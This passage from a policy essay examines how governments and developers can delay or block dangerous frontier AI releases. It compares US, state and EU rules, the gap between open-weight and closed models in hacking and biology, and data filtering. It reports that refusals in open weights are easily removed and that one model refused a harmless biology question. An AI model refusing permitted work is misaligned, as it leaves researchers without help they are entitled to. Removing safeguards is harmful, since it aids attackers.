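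The order's test covers only hacking, so it sets no federal threshold for biology. CAISI does examine biological and chemical risks, under agreements that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes as voluntary. In May, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The public may learn little from these tests, since Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it publishes many of its results.

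California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives.

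SB 53 covers biological weapons more fully than vulnerability discovery. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, whoever asks for it. It includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that found flaws for a human hacker might fall outside it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company like Anthropic, which investors recently valued at $965 billion. A company could be fined for breaking its own published framework, but it could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

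New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it dropped the ban in the final agreement with the governor.

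The EU AI Act gives a government the most power after release. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

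A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Every signatory must assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking, among other risks. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, to send the Commission a report on the model by the time of release, and normally to use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The developer still makes the first decision about release, and a recall can't retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded.

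### The bills before Congress

None of these rules gives American officials a clear power to block a dangerous model, so several people have drafted federal laws that would. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would run the programme itself, so the bill does not need to license private evaluators. The government would also not have to prove that a model was dangerous before stopping a developer that refused to take part. But a developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests, because the bill requires only participation.

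On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If the final wording overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would remove duties that developers already have or soon will.

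Licensing evaluators matters because a developer that can hire any evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. A government can withdraw the licence of an evaluator that approves everything, but it can also do so because it dislikes an evaluator's findings. Few organisations can test models' biological abilities well, so strict licensing could leave developers waiting for those that qualify. Congress could reduce that problem by licensing evaluators separately for biology and cybersecurity.

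The standard of proof matters more, and it would affect cyber and biological cases very differently. In a cyber case, officials could show a judge a working exploit for software that hospitals use. In a biological case, they would have exam scores, expert ratings and trials with wide margins of error, and probably no known attacker, so they could almost never show that a catastrophe was imminent. In the earlier example of a developer's decision, which used invented numbers, delay was the better choice even at a 3.6% chance that the model was dangerous, but no court would accept that chance as proof of imminent catastrophe.

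The standard also seems harder to meet than the one proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which a court hearing would help provide. Congress could keep the hearing but lower the standard, for example by letting officials delay a model for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion and requiring stronger evidence for anything longer.

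### Independent evaluators, legal protection and fixed triggers

The NSA's director oversees the test for covered models and decides which models have met it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider would catch a mistake. Liu proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants officials to publish the criteria for trusted partners, because early access is valuable and outsiders don't know how to qualify.

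These centres know more about cybersecurity than about virology, so other evaluators would need to test for biological risks. SecureBio wants tests that different organisations can run in the same way, so that scores are comparable across models. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a related scheme in which developers would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and receive a seal of approval if they passed.

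SecureBio proposes protecting developers from lawsuits if they test their models and address the risks they find. Without that protection, a company may prefer not to test, because a victim's lawyer could later use evidence of any danger it found. SecureBio is right to require developers to address the risks too, since protection for testing alone would reward a company for passing an easy test. Congress would have to make the protection lapse if a developer hid results or weakened its safeguards afterwards.

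Developers mostly object to the delay. OpenAI called the government reviews of its model in June unsustainable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review takes 30 days and a company releases a new model every 60 days. Reviewing every model would take up half the time in which each one is the company's newest product. If only one model in four scored high enough on quick tests to trigger the full review, the average delay would fall to 7.5 days. A fixed trigger would therefore greatly reduce the delay from independent review, but it would have to be set cautiously, because a dangerous model that scored below it would get no review at all.

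Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it, and detailed biological results could help an attacker. Neither concern justifies hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish its framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Leaving them out is particularly bad because review before release matters most for open-source models, which nobody can withdraw.

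Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over a model's output. The June order makes this a practical concern, whatever Lutnick's motives were. Independent evaluators would help only if officials had to publish a reason for departing from the evaluators' findings. An emergency order could also expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it, so that a company would not have to negotiate with the department that had shut down its product.

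*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complains that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and private pressure. Congress could instead decide in advance which test results would trigger which responses. If a bypass unlocked only what other public models could already do, the developer might have to repair it within 30 days. If it unlocked much more, public access would be suspended until the developer fixed it. Had such a rule existed in June, CAISI could have run the comparison that Anthropic ran, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online during the repair. The rule would have to name a fixed set of models for the comparison, to avoid the rising baseline that weakens Anthropic's severity scale.

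## What blocking one model achieves when others follow

The June order took only Anthropic's models offline. Blocking one developer's models mostly delays attackers, because they no longer need those models once another developer offers the same dangerous ability without comparable safeguards.

Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model in January, a careful rival offers a similar model with safeguards in April, and a third company publishes the weights of another similar model in July. Withholding the first model for three months gives the public three months of protection, but withholding it for a year gives only about six months, because attackers can download the third company's model from July. After July, the developer is mostly depriving its own customers. A rival could also shorten the wait by stealing the withheld model or training on its answers.

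### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding closed models that did about as well, and comparing release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for general AI ability and for cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, with earlier closed models.

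| Estimate | Area | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The overall gap may be larger than Epoch AI's figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI found a similar pattern when it gave GLM-5.2 an unpublished programming test. The model did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 above the later Opus 4.7.

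In cybersecurity, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July estimate suggested that open models were catching up. AISI warned that they might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April, but they did so within months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new practice networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

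Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. So outside observers were roughly right when they estimated in April that defenders had about six or seven months.

The evidence on biology is much thinner and doesn't show how large the gap is in months. In April SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models and found it at or near the top of every question test, but this ranking doesn't show how far behind the other models were. CAISI's results suggest that the gap in scientific knowledge is small. On a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, while on ExploitBench they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. However, both science scores are close to the maximum, which could hide a larger gap, and the test doesn't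 measure laboratory judgement.

### What the leading open-weight models could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

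Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a practice network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which would partly make up for a lower success rate.

Attackers may not need an open model as good as Mythos at finding flaws, because a weaker model can build exploits from the fixes that defenders publish. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

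In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked six models a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models, but a researcher refused by one model can evidently get a good answer from another, and so could someone who intends harm.

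The developers published little about safeguards. Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI ran its own tests. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

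Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. Along with the weights, Moonshot published a technical report and software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder. The software is equally useful to researchers and to anyone who wants to run the model where Moonshot can't monitor it.

### Stolen weights and distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights catches up with the developer at once, and if they publish the weights, so does everyone else. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft wouldn't help novices, but it could greatly help a state weapons programme. Blocking a release doesn't remove this risk, because the developer still has to store the model.

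Distillation, or training a model on another's answers, is slower and copies less. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. A rival can't train on answers that a hosted model refuses to give, which might explain why Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks but was far behind the leading models at hacking. If so, blocking an ability on a public service also makes it harder to copy, so the block delays rivals longer than it otherwise would.

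But Kimi K3 also trailed in mathematics, where hosted models answer questions freely, so blocked answers probably don't fully explain the gap in hacking. Whatever the cause, Moonshot had a much stronger model three months later.

### What a downloaded model leaves behind

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 hazardous, borderline and harmless biology prompts to track how the safeguards on hosted models change after release. In one week, the share of harmless and borderline prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added or tightened a filter around the model.

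Z.ai can't make such changes to copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers, and whoever runs a copy can leave out any filter. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse those refusals easily. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so the results show the least that someone could get from the model.

Other companies still have some control over how open-weight models are used. Many users pay a hosting company to run the largest ones for them, and the host can screen requests and close accounts. Websites that distribute weights can decline to list a dangerous model. These measures would stop some novices, but a determined attacker could find another host or rent computers directly.

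The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper and three co-authors describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

The predictions can't establish how likely an attack is. But including distributors is sensible, because each developer's safety framework covers only its own actions. An attack that used an open-weight model could depend on one company's decision to publish the model and another's decision to host it without screening.

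### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training text. Nobody can switch this protection off, because the model never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on dual-use biology. They did as well as ordinary models on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, roughly the text of 2,000 books, and largely failed.

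Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, but it has serious limits. The experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might find and use what its developer had removed. Someone with more data and computing power could also train the model for longer, which might restore the missing knowledge. Developers have to filter the text before the main training run, so they can't fix a finished model this way.

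Filtering would probably help much less with hacking. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them has most of the knowledge it needs to find their flaws, so developers couldn't remove that knowledge without ruining the model for programmers.

### Whether one developer should act alone

The argument for acting alone applies even to a temporary block. Anthropic kept Mythos-level models from the public for nine weeks, well short of the months open-weight developers needed to catch up. The fixes defenders made during that head start still protect people now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

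A block might also encourage other companies to be careful. OpenAI delayed Astra four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's own framework already called for precautions, so Anthropic's influence is hard to establish. Moonshot and Z.ai did not withhold their weights, though China's government could make them do so. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, but Moonshot was still publishing weights in November. Such a shift would widen the gap more than anything an American company could do alone.

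Open release also has supporters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Both arguments have merit, but Delangue's applies best to organisations with skilled security staff, like Hugging Face.

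The main argument against acting alone is that a careful company will lose customers, money and researchers to a less careful one, which will then lead the field. This is a strong argument against a long pause in training, because the company would give up its technical lead. It is much weaker against limits on release, because a company that withholds a model can keep improving it internally and sell a restricted version, as Anthropic did.

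Anthropic nevertheless accepted the argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The earlier policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but under the new policy it no longer has to point to such a rival. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause if named competitors did the same. That would have addressed the fear of falling behind, although someone would have had to verify that the competitors had stopped.

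Competitors can't rely on another company's voluntary pause when they plan their own, because that company can end it at any time. The pause Anthropic announced on 30 November is an example.

OpenAI has kept its commitments but added an exception. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

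OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's would prevent two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. It has little effect if the rival has almost no safeguards, because nearly any safeguard would then meet it. The condition about overall risk matters more. Suppose that 60 of 100 would-be attackers would switch to a dangerous open-weight model, while the other 40 lack the skill or patience to set one up. OpenAI's safeguards would still stop some of those 40, so removing the safeguards would add to the risk even though the rival's model was already public.
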